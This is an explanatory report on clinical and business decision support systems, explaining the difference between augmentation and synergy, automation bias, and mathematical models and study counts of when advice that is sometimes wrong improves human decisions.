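# Decision support systems: why their usefulness depends on the task and the person

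## What is a decision support system, and what does it mean for one to be useful?

A decision support system is a computer system that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Breast cancer screening is a typical case. A radiologist looks at four X-ray images, two views of each breast, and classifies the examination as normal or suspicious. A program called Transpara displays its own assessment beside the images. It outlines each suspicious spot and gives it a risk score in percent, as *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* describes, and it scores the whole examination from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, scores of 1 to 7 mean low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate risk, and 10 elevated risk, and roughly a tenth of all examinations receive each score.

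A score of 10 is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Standard screening in Sweden finds about five cancers per thousand women, according to figures in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Even if all of those cancers scored 10, more than nine in ten women with that score would be healthy. The radiologist has to decide whether to call a particular woman back, and whether to drop her own suspicion because the score is 3.

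Whether a program counts as decision support depends on the job people give it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three jobs for the same kind of software. It can replace one of the two radiologists who normally read each examination, sort examinations by expected risk before anyone reads them, or assist a radiologist who is about to decide. Only the third job is decision support in the full sense. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes the World Health Organization's principle that in medicine "the final decision should remain with humans", but warns that a person who is nominally in charge may gradually become less able to catch the system's errors.

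### From sales models to chatbots

Decision support grew out of research on how organisations decide, much of it done at the Carnegie Institute of Technology around 1960, and became a separate field in the mid-1970s. Its first users were managers whose problems were too loosely structured to solve with a formula. *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2001) describes one such problem. In 1982 the drug company Syntex had 430 sales representatives in the United States, was adding 40 a year, and planned to keep dividing them among seven products in the same proportions. A consultant helped its executives estimate how each product's sales would respond to more or fewer representatives. An optimisation model could then use those estimates to recommend how large the sales force should be and how to divide it among the products.

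For expert systems, which spread in the 1980s, builders wrote down specialists' knowledge as facts and rules, and the program drew conclusions from them. Mistral, an Italian system that has monitored the Ridracoli dam since 1992, uses instrument readings to diagnose the dam's condition. Predictive models such as Transpara need no hand-written rules, because a learning algorithm fits them to large numbers of past cases. The newest systems are chatbots that run on large language models, which learn from text and answer almost any question in ordinary prose.

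With each step, the systems handled a wider range of problems, and their output arguably became harder to check. A Syntex executive could dispute the assumed response for a single drug. A radiologist cannot dispute a neural network's assumptions in this way, but she can look again at the spot it marked. Sánchez suggests that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, though nobody has tested this directly.

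Systems also differ in what they show the user. A sales dashboard supplies only information, while Transpara's score is a prediction. The Syntex model recommended how many representatives to assign to a drug and showed the profit to expect. A warning appears only when the program detects trouble, such as possible sepsis in a hospital patient, so users tend to draw conclusions from its absence as well. A critique comes after the user's own answer. For example, a doctor enters a diagnosis and the program returns objections to it. A recommendation includes a value judgment that a prediction does not. A 20 per cent chance of cancer becomes a reason for a biopsy only after someone has weighed the harm of missing a tumour against the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, and a system that recommends the biopsy has that judgment built in.

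### Four meanings of "useful"

Suppose a doctor alone is right in 80 cases out of 100 (unaided accuracy), a program alone in 90 (aid-alone accuracy), and the doctor with the program in 85 (aided accuracy). The doctor's gain of five cases is augmentation, which means that a person does better with the aid than without it. Synergy requires the aided person to do better than the aid alone as well, and there is none here because 85 is less than 90. A hospital whose doctors must make the decision in any case will care about augmentation. If the hospital could lawfully let the program decide, it also has to consider whether there is synergy.

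A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, shows that how well a system performs alone can differ greatly from how much it helps its users. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The statistical uncertainty around the difference between the two groups ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of eight, so a modest benefit remains possible.

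Usefulness can also mean the same quality for less time or money. The best evidence of this comes from MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that randomised 105,934 women. In one group, a program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and marked suspicious areas for them; in the other, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers (tumours that come to light between screening rounds) per thousand women with the program and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for "no worse". Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with the program and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. Reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according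 to Sánchez. MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening service and did not measure how much better an individual radiologist reads with the program.

The remaining meaning is that the help feels useful to users, which they can report themselves. Such feelings influence which systems people adopt and keep using, so it matters whether the feelings track performance.

### When users misjudge the help

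Two sets of experiments involving the Rotterdam School of Management suggest that they often do not. In the earlier set, Lilien and colleagues gave 112 MBA students, working in pairs, the Syntex problem and a problem from the company ABB Electric, which asked them to choose 20 of 88 customers for extra marketing. Every team had the same data in Excel, and some also had a decision model in the spreadsheet. In the ABB problem, a sales manager urged the team to pursue the biggest customers, although the gains lay with customers who were wavering between ABB and a competitor. The ABB model calculated how likely each customer was to buy from each supplier but did not recommend which customers to target. The Syntex model recommended how to divide the sales force and projected the profit.

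Teams with a model made better decisions on both problems, as measured by the revenue or profit their choices would probably have brought. On Syntex, the model also raised both satisfaction with the decision and the rating of the software. On ABB, it raised neither by a statistically significant amount, and the teams without it reported learning slightly more. Three senior academics then graded the written recommendations without knowing who had used a model, and their grades did not distinguish teams that had used a model from teams that had not. The length of the written justification influenced the grades most, and on Syntex the teams with the model wrote shorter justifications.

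One can object that the researchers computed Syntex profits from the same response estimates that the model optimised, which gave its users an advantage. They respond that Syntex's real results over the following three years closely matched those estimates. For ABB, they calibrated the scoring to sales gains that the company had recorded. The journal version, *DSS effectiveness in marketing resource allocation decisions* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2004), keeps the main conclusion that users made objectively better decisions but did not dependably see those decisions as better.

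*Help that is not recognized* (Althuizen, Reichel and Wierenga, 2012) describes a "serious disconnect" between how people rated decision support systems and how well they performed with them. In the first experiment, people thought up ideas for a business problem, and the researchers scored the number and quality of the ideas. In the second, people designed a marketing campaign with one of two support systems or with none. A plain-language account from the Rotterdam School of Management (2014) reports no significant positive correlation between ratings and performance in either experiment. Some correlations were significantly negative, meaning that people who performed better tended to rate the system lower. Users did give higher ratings when they finished sooner. This makes sense because they could notice the time saved but couldn't compare their campaign with the weaker one they would have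 designed alone.

*Biases in usefulness assessment* similarly reports that participants in a series of group experiments consistently rated software as less useful than computer monitoring showed it to be. People can also overestimate usefulness. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a commercial model for predicting sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez relates that when researchers did evaluate it, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how often the model was wrong overall.

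Users' ratings of a decision support system can become more accurate with feedback. In *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2009) found that when a system gave two types of feedback together, users' understanding of the problem moved closer to the system's model, and their opinion of the system then improved. Either type alone had little effect on their understanding.

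### Fit between task, technology and person

Measured usefulness also varies. Of eleven early experiments that Lilien and colleagues cite from an older review, six found better performance with a decision support system, four found no difference and one found worse performance. In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, Goodhue and Thompson (1995) proposed that a technology improves someone's performance only if the person uses it and it fits the task, an explanation that became standard in information-systems research. Fit also depends on the user. A university review of the theory, *task technology fit*, treats it as an interdependence of individual, technology and task. For example, Transpara's marks suit a radiologist, who can inspect the marked spot and form a view, but a doctor with no training in mammograms could only accept or ignore them.

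Goodhue and Thompson tested their model on more than 600 people in two companies and called it "moderately supported". They measured performance by employees' self-reports, which is a weak measure in light of the Rotterdam results. The theory can also become circular if "fit" comes to mean whatever turned out to work. It is informative only if someone can state in advance which features matter. Accuracy is an obvious candidate. In *The impact of the quality of a marketing decision support system*, van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga (1996) tested it in a marketing simulation and found that players whose system made more precise predictions outperformed players with a less precise one.

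### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, as when a driver turns into a closed road because her navigation app directed her there. Under-reliance means rejecting the aid when it is right, as when she dismisses the app's detour and gets stuck in a traffic jam. Both terms describe single decisions, and neither implies that the person was foolish. Someone who always follows a program that is right 95 times in 100 will over-rely the other five times, but always following it may still be the best policy available to her.

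Automation bias, the tendency to favour an aid's output over other evidence, underlies many of these decisions. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the aid did not flag. A writer who accepts a spell-checker's "correction" of a surname that was already right makes an error of commission. If he sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because no red line appeared, he makes an error of omission. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) credits the concept to Mosier and Skitka, and the early research concerned pilots.

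Medicine has examples of both errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth of cases they prescribed heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners that the patient did not need. Sánchez describes an example of omission from an eye-tracking experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to mark was 71 per cent when they read alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in a working clinic.

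Complacency is paying less attention to a system because it has usually worked, as when a driver with a parking sensor stops looking over his shoulder. It overlaps with automation bias, since errors of omission go unnoticed when nobody is watching. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because it comes from a program. For example, a hiker whose weather app was wrong last Sunday goes back to judging by the clouds, although the app has the better record. Five radiology societies warn of both tendencies in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

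*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee doctors who read breast images, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That rule also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. To find out how many errors the advice caused, researchers need to compare these answers with unaided ones.

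Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, by interface and by how far users are accountable for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found variation among the studies it collected, with nine showing automation bias and four showing none. All four had given specialists tasks from their own field. Five of the nine had paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a stranger would reoffend.

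## When can advice that is sometimes wrong improve a decision?

A decision aid can improve a user's decisions even if she follows some wrong advice and rejects some right advice. Whether it does depends on a few probabilities. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) combines them in a simple model.

In their example, the aid is right in 70 per cent of cases and the user, working unaided, in 60 per cent. She knows that the aid makes mistakes, so she thinks over each piece of advice before accepting or rejecting it. If she rejects it, she has to solve the problem in the time that remains, and her accuracy on those cases drops to 40 per cent. Suppose that she accepts half of the advice, and that she is no more likely to accept it when it is right than when it is wrong. Then:

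aided accuracy = (.7 × .5) + (.4 × .5) = .55

She would have done better to ignore the aid (.60), and better still to accept everything it recommended (.70).

Part of this loss comes from the time she spent on advice she then rejected. If she lost no time this way, she would score (.7 × .5) + (.6 × .5) = .65, halfway between her own accuracy and the aid's. The rest comes from choosing at random. If she accepts a share r of the advice at random, her accuracy is .4 + .3r, so she has to accept two thirds of it to get back to .60, and she can never exceed .70. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, likewise find that when people follow advice without regard to whether it is right, following more of it raises their expected accuracy. A new interface can therefore improve results by making users more compliant, even if they are no better at spotting errors.

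Lehner and colleagues argue that nobody should assume, without strong reasons, that users do better than chance at spotting bad advice. Beating chance would require the weaker problem-solver to tell the stronger one's right answers from its wrong ones before working on the problem. This argument is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a crossword clue, and a user may have information that the aid lacks, such as that a patient with a racing pulse has just run for a bus.

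### How much discernment is enough

The model's second equation allows for discernment, meaning that the user accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose the aid is right 70 per cent of the time and the user alone is right 40 per cent of the time. She accepts 70 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong. She can reach a right answer by accepting right advice (.7 × .7 = .49), by rejecting right advice and solving the problem herself (.7 × .3 × .4 = .084), or by rejecting wrong advice and solving the problem herself (.3 × .7 × .4 = .084). The total is about .66, which is augmentation because it exceeds her unaided accuracy, but the aid alone would still have done better.

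If she accepts 90 per cent of the right advice and still accepts 30 per cent of the wrong advice, the same calculation gives .63 + .028 + .084 = .742. She is now more accurate than either she or the aid would be alone, which is synergy. She improved only by accepting more of the right advice, and is no better than before at rejecting wrong advice.

A general condition follows from comparing her with someone who accepts everything. Let p be the aid's accuracy, a the share of right advice she accepts, b the share of wrong advice she accepts, and u her accuracy after rejecting advice. She gains on the aid when she rejects wrong advice and then finds the right answer, which happens in (1 − p)(1 − b)u of all cases. She loses when she rejects right advice and then gets the answer wrong, which happens in p(1 − a)(1 − u) of them. The gains exceed the losses when:

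(1 − b) / (1 − a) > [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [u / (1 − u)]

The left side is how many times as likely she is to reject wrong advice as right advice. The right side is the aid's odds of being right divided by her own odds of being right after she rejects its advice. In the example, those odds are 7 to 3 and 2 to 3, so she has to be 3.5 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. The user who accepted 70 per cent of right advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice was only 2.3 times as likely, and the user who accepted 90 and 30 per cent was seven times as likely.

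If the aid improves and is right 95 per cent of the time, the required ratio rises to 28.5. Even a user who rejected all the wrong advice could then reject no more than 3.5 per cent of the right advice and still beat the aid alone. The user who accepts 90 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice would score .91, up from .742 with the old aid, but the new aid alone would score .95. A better aid can therefore help its users more while preventing synergy.

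Augmentation is easier to achieve. Accepted advice helps the user when it is right and she would have been wrong, and it hurts her when it is wrong and she would have been right. If her unaided accuracy is U, she comes out ahead when:

p·a·(1 − u) − (1 − p)·b·u > U − u

The right side is the accuracy she loses by deliberating, which is .2 in the example. If the acceptance rates are 70 and 30 per cent, the left side is .294 − .036 = .258. This is more than .2, so the aid is worth having.

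Even an aid that is less accurate than its user can help. Lehner and colleagues give the case of an aid that is right 55 per cent of the time and a very discerning user who accepts 90 per cent of its right advice and 10 per cent of its wrong advice. Together they are right 68 per cent of the time. Advice can also help a user who has no idea when the aid is likely to fail but a fair idea of when she herself will. Suppose she correctly predicts 70 per cent of the time whether she would solve a problem, works alone when she expects to succeed, and takes the advice otherwise. If the prediction takes no time and the aid's successes are unrelated to hers, she gets 42 per cent of all cases right alone and another 32 per cent by following the aid, for a total of about 74 per cent.

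The overall rate at which people follow advice is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an aid that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. She is right every time if she overrides all the wrong advice and can always correct it, but in only a third of cases if all the advice she overrides was right.

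### When the user and the aid make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the user is equally likely to solve a problem whether or not the aid gets it right. This is often unrealistic, because both may have learned from the same textbooks or looked at the same image. Lehner and colleagues considered the extreme case where the aid is right whenever the unaided user would be, and obtained an accuracy of .67. They compared this with their earlier result for a user who accepts 70 and 30 per cent, and concluded that shared errors have a small effect. But the earlier result assumed that the user's accuracy falls to .4 after rejecting advice, while the new one assumed it stays at .6.

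With .6 in both calculations, the effect is larger. If the user's errors are independent of the aid's, she scores .49 + (.7 × .3 × .6) + (.3 × .7 × .6) = .742. If the aid is right on every problem she can solve, rejecting wrong advice never helps her, because she cannot solve those problems either, and she scores .49 + .18 + 0 = .67. Failing on the same problems as the aid lowers her score by seven points and eliminates the synergy, leaving her below the aid's own .70. If she can instead solve every problem that the aid gets wrong, she scores .79.

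Shared errors also lower the highest accuracy a user can reach with an aid. If the aid is right in 70 per cent of cases, the user is right in 60 per cent, and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 88 per cent (1 − .3 × .4). If the user is never right where the aid is wrong, that figure falls to 70 per cent, and she cannot be more accurate than the aid, however well she judges when to trust it. Lehner and colleagues conclude that building aids to imitate human experts may be a mistake.

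A second opinion is likewise more useful when its errors are independent of those in the first. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an aid each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that she is ill is 6.5 per cent. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83 per cent. If they always flag the same people, it remains 6.5 per cent.

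An aid can leave someone worse off if they treat an error it shares with them as independent confirmation. Amin and colleagues describe the gain from an aid as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using that information badly. They study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when both draw on the same evidence. Suppose that a doctor's estimate averages ten equally informative clues, and the aid's estimate averages four, three of which she already has. If she counted all eleven clues once each, her average squared error would be 9 per cent lower than without the aid. If she treats the aid's estimate as independent, she counts three clues twice, and her error is 2 per cent higher than without the aid, even though the aid gave her a new clue.

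In this simple version of the model, with no prior expectation about the answer, double counting raises the squared error by at most an eighth, and only when the aid is weaker than the user. Amin and colleagues find that with little overlap, even a naive user gains from the aid. With moderate overlap, a strong aid helps her but a weak one hurts. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the aid decide alone. They expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as models improve, as long as the models keep drawing on the same pool of information. A new sensor, or a change in what doctors look at, would change the overlap.

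Users often do not know how good an aid is, especially on a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a user can adjust her forecast towards the aid's and be sure of improving it on average. If she knew exactly how both sets of forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in the aid would help. If she knows only that the aid's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth, the answer depends on the errors. When the errors are uncorrelated or tend to run in opposite directions, a small adjustment is guaranteed to help. When they run in the same direction, the guarantee requires:

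γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her error and the aid's, δ is the smallest covariance between the aid's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. The more error she and the aid share, the better the aid or the noisier her own forecasts must be for the advice to improve her decision.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 models. It was .963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and .216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure is high partly because the events either happen or don't. Two forecasters who both answer "50 per cent" every time have perfectly correlated errors, because neither can foresee the outcome. Still, a user gains nothing from consulting a model that lacks the same information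 the user lacks.

Asking the model to reason against the obvious answer lowered the correlation on the social science experiments to −.338, the only negative value from any prompt. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts worked slightly better than before, with a squared error about 6 per cent below the best that the human forecasts could achieve alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes an exact correlation above which synergy is impossible. However, this limit rises with accuracy in the paper's approximate formula but falls in its explanation, so it is not yet a safe guide.

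### Counting who corrects whom

Lehner's equations depend on probabilities that are hard to observe, such as how often a user would have been right after rejecting advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, start from outcomes that experimenters can count. A person gives an answer, sees the aid's answer and then makes a final decision. Each of the three is either right or wrong, so there are eight possible "reliance patterns". Each pattern has a three-digit code in the same order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 101 means the user was right, the aid was wrong, and the user kept her answer.

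| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final answer wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final answer right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | User kept a wrong answer against right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | User switched to right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | User gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | User kept a right answer against wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
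| 110 | Both right, final answer wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, final answer right | 947 | 6,464 |

The condition for synergy, which is their Theorem 4, takes two lines of subtraction. The patterns ending in 1 are the right final decisions, those with 1 in the middle are the aid's right answers, and those beginning with 1 are the user's. After cancelling the patterns that appear on both sides:

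aided − aid alone = (101 − 010) − (110 − 001)

aided − unaided = (011 − 100) − (110 − 001)

Synergy means that both results are positive. Campagner and colleagues call it "human correction" when 101 is more common than 010, so that users who overrule the aid are more often right than wrong. They call it "algorithmic correction" when 011 is more common than 100, so that users who switch to the aid's answer are more often right than wrong. The final bracket covers the unusual cases where the user agreed with the aid and then changed her mind. If that never happens, synergy requires both kinds of correction and nothing else. If, in addition, the aid is more accurate than the unaided user, human correction is enough, because anyone who beats the aid must also beat the unaided user.

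In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with a simulated aid. The first line gives (202 − 238) − (11 − 1) = −46, so the radiologists made 46 fewer right decisions with the aid than it would have made alone. The second gives (46 − 21) − 10 = 15, so they made 15 more than they did unaided. Across 1,548 decisions, accuracy was 76 per cent unaided, 77 per cent aided and 80 per cent for the aid alone. In the colorectal study, endoscopists assessed video clips of lesions with a real AI tool. They made (954 − 251) − (173 − 245) = 775 more right decisions with the tool than it would have made alone, and (827 − 540) + 72 = 359 more than they did unaided. Accuracy was 77 per cent unaided, 80 per cent aided and 73 per cent for the tool alone.

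Campagner and colleagues applied the same count to seven sets of clinical data. Users did better with the aid than without it in all seven, but there was synergy only in the colorectal study, a study of spinal X-rays and one of ulcerative colitis. In those three, unaided users were slightly more accurate than the aid. In the other four, the aid was more accurate by 3 to 11 percentage points, and human correction failed. They call this a "dominance trap". In their view, a strong aid can make people less ready to step in, so that they no longer catch its errors.

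Their counts support a different explanation. In the four studies without synergy, users who were right when the aid was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the colorectal study, where there was synergy. Under-reliance held users back in the four studies. When they were wrong and the aid was right, they kept their own answer in 59 to 84 per cent of cases. The knee radiologists did this 238 times and switched only 46 times. If they had accepted the aid's correct advice in 47 of those 238 cases, with everything else unchanged, they would have beaten the aid.

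Part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic. If the aid is more accurate than the user, cases in which only the aid is right outnumber those in which only the user is right, so the user has more chances to overrule it wrongly than rightly. This is why the required ratio in Lehner's model rises with the aid's accuracy. The seven studies also involved different tasks and people, so they cannot show what would have happened to one group of doctors as its aid improved.

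Some of the gains may come from looking at a case twice. In 245 colorectal decisions, the endoscopist's first answer and the tool's advice were both wrong but the final answer was right, so the tool is unlikely to have corrected the error. In the ulcerative colitis study, users made a net 70 more right decisions than they had unaided, and 37 of those came from cases where the aid agreed with their first answer. Everyone answered, saw the aid and answered again, so these counts cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of looking twice.

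The same counts cast doubt on a popular standard called "appropriate reliance", which users meet if they accept right advice more often than they reject it and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. The ulcerative colitis users failed the first half, keeping a wrong answer against right advice 345 times and switching 174 times, but they still achieved synergy. Users can also meet the standard without achieving synergy. For example, a user might switch in 30 of the 50 cases where only the aid is right, and keep her answer in 10 of the 15 cases where only she is right. She meets the standard, but the aid alone would have made ten more right decisions, because she overruled it wrongly 20 times and rightly 10 times.

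### What no fixed rule can guarantee

A hospital cannot tell from its doctors' overall accuracy and the aid's overall accuracy whether the two should be combined. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) show why in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by .75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by .5. Two types of patient are equally common. The doctors' average error is 1 on the first type and .5 on the second, while the algorithm's is .35 on the first and .65 on the second.

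If the doctors rely mainly on themselves for the first type and mainly on the algorithm for the second, they favor the less accurate source each time, and the combined error is .79, worse than either alone. If they instead give the algorithm three quarters of the weight on the first type and one quarter on the second, the combined error is .53, still slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If those weights and both averages stay the same but the strengths are more uneven, so that the doctors' errors are 1.15 and .35 and the algorithm's are .2 and .8, the combined error falls to .45. That is lower than either alone, so there is synergy.

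Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy is impossible in their model if one party is at least as good on every type of case, or if the user gives the aid the same weight on every type. The user has to rely on the aid more where its advantage is greater. Synergy is still possible when both find the same cases hard, such as blurry images, as long as one does much better on them than the other. Synergy also cannot improve decisions for every type of patient compared with the doctor alone, because the aid would then have to be better than the doctor on every type, which rules synergy out. In the last example, the error for the second type of patient rises from .35 to .46 with the aid.

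These proofs assume that the combined error on each type of case lies between the two separate errors. This assumption is reasonable when a user chooses between two diagnoses, but it can fail when she averages two numbers. If one sales forecast is 10 too high and another is 10 too low, their average is correct, so a constant weight can produce synergy.

Knowing each party's confidence does not solve the problem either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that both parties are perfectly calibrated, so that when either gives a 90 per cent chance of disease, 90 per cent of those patients are ill. They show that any fixed rule for turning the two stated chances into a yes-or-no decision will be less accurate than the worse party in some settings, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party.

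In a small example, a doctor and an aid both assess the same 15 patients, giving each either a 90 or a 40 per cent chance of disease. They agree on 90 for nine patients and on 40 for four. They disagree about the other two, each giving one 90 and the other 40. In one hospital, all nine patients with an agreed 90 are ill, as are two of the four with an agreed 40, but neither of the disputed patients is. In another hospital, eight of the nine, one of the four and both disputed patients are ill. In both hospitals, the doctor and the aid are perfectly calibrated, and each alone is right about 12 of the 15 patients.

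The rule "follow whoever is more confident" classifies both disputed patients as ill, because 90 per cent is further from an even chance than 40 per cent is. It gives 11 right answers in the first hospital, fewer than the doctor or the aid gets alone, and 13 in the second. The stated chances and the individual accuracies are the same in both hospitals, so only a record of what happened to patients on whom the doctor and the aid disagreed could show how the hospitals differ.

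The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of synergy, but the second hospital shows that synergy is still possible. Peng and colleagues identify one safe exception, which is to defer to a calibrated party when it is completely certain. A doctor could then leave every decision to the aid except where she is sure that it is wrong. But to be calibrated, she would have to be right every time she claimed to be sure, and few doctors could promise that. Otherwise, a rule for combining the two parties' answers requires either that their errors be independent or that there be data on how their answers relate to the truth. Selective automation is also based on such data.

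Even with independent errors and perfect use of the advice, the gains are often modest. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that a user can gain from an aid that only says yes or no, such as an alarm. They measured the ability to tell a signal from noise by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence when a signal is present and when it is absent. The best combined value is approximately:

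√(d′user² + d′aid² − .3 × d′user × d′aid)

If half of the cases contain a signal and both kinds of error are equally serious, a detector with a d′ of 1 is right about 69 per cent of the time. Two such detectors together can reach a d′ of 1.3, or about 74 per cent. An aid with a d′ of .5 raises a user with a d′ of 1 to about 71 per cent. An aid with a d′ of 2 is right 84 per cent of the time alone, and the same user adds less than one percentage point. Combining the user and the aid helps most when they are about equally good. When one is much better, a small error in how much the user trusts the aid can make the pair less accurate than the better one alone.

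These limits are much lower than the ceiling in Lehner's model. If two independent detectors are each right 69 per cent of the time, at least one of them will be right in about 90 per cent of cases, but the best possible way of combining their answers is right in 74 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the user would have to know which detector was right every time they disagreed, and her evidence is usually too weak for that. An aid that showed how strong its evidence was, instead of only sounding an alarm, could raise the limit to about 76 per cent.

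### Effort, learning and the cost of errors

All of these models measure an aid's value by how often the final decision is right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that this ignores both the size of the gain and the work it takes. A team that is half a point more accurate than either the doctor or the aid alone counts as a success even if every decision takes twice as long. Lehner's model includes time only as a loss of accuracy after the user rejects advice, so it leaves out the minutes spent checking advice that the user then accepts. Ignoring effort can also make an aid look worse than it is. Meyer and Kuchar point out that even a rather inaccurate aid may be worth having if it saves its user the effort of watching for trouble.

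The models also treat people's abilities as fixed, but a user who finds out how her cases ended may learn where the aid tends to fail, which would improve her discernment. Lehner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked greatly improved performance. A user who accepts nearly everything gets less practice at solving problems alone, and may become less accurate when she rejects the aid's advice. Ferrario and colleagues add that researchers can establish synergy only once they know the right answers. A doctor who did well with last year's version of an aid cannot tell from that record whether to follow today's advice, and she may not do as well after an update.

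Finally, counting right answers treats every error as equally bad. Suppose an aid screening 1,000 patients misses 10 cancers and raises 50 false alarms, so it is right 94 per cent of the time. A doctor using the aid misses 20 cancers and raises 30 false alarms, so she is right 95 per cent of the time. If she is less accurate than that without the aid, this counts as synergy, because the two together are more accurate than either alone. But if missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the aid's errors alone cause 150 units of harm, while the errors of the doctor using it cause 230.

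## On which tasks does support help?

On average, people do better with an AI system than without one, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found this by pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. The experiments all used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, so some of the tasks were writing or design rather than decisions.

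The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, speed or graders' scores. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores typically vary), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Suppose unaided doctors average 70 per cent on a set of cases, aided doctors average 75, and the standard deviation is 10 points. Then g is about 0.5, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the average aided doctor does better than 69 per cent of the unaided ones. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the same gain would give a g of 1, so a large g doesn't necessarily mean that many more patients get the right diagnosis.

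Aided people outperformed unaided people by a g of 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, aided people did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by a g of 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). In this report's terms, there was augmentation on average but no synergy.

The same three researchers found this pattern in an earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The averages were 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that these averages mostly describe older and often simple classifiers, and may not apply to current systems. But the newer review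 covers almost entirely different papers, and its averages are similar.

### Why the average predicts so little

The results differ far more than chance would explain. The I² statistic estimates the share of variation between results that is not due to sampling error. In *AutoAnalysis* it is 92.9 per cent for augmentation and 93.8 per cent for synergy, so most of the variation would remain even if every experiment had been very large.

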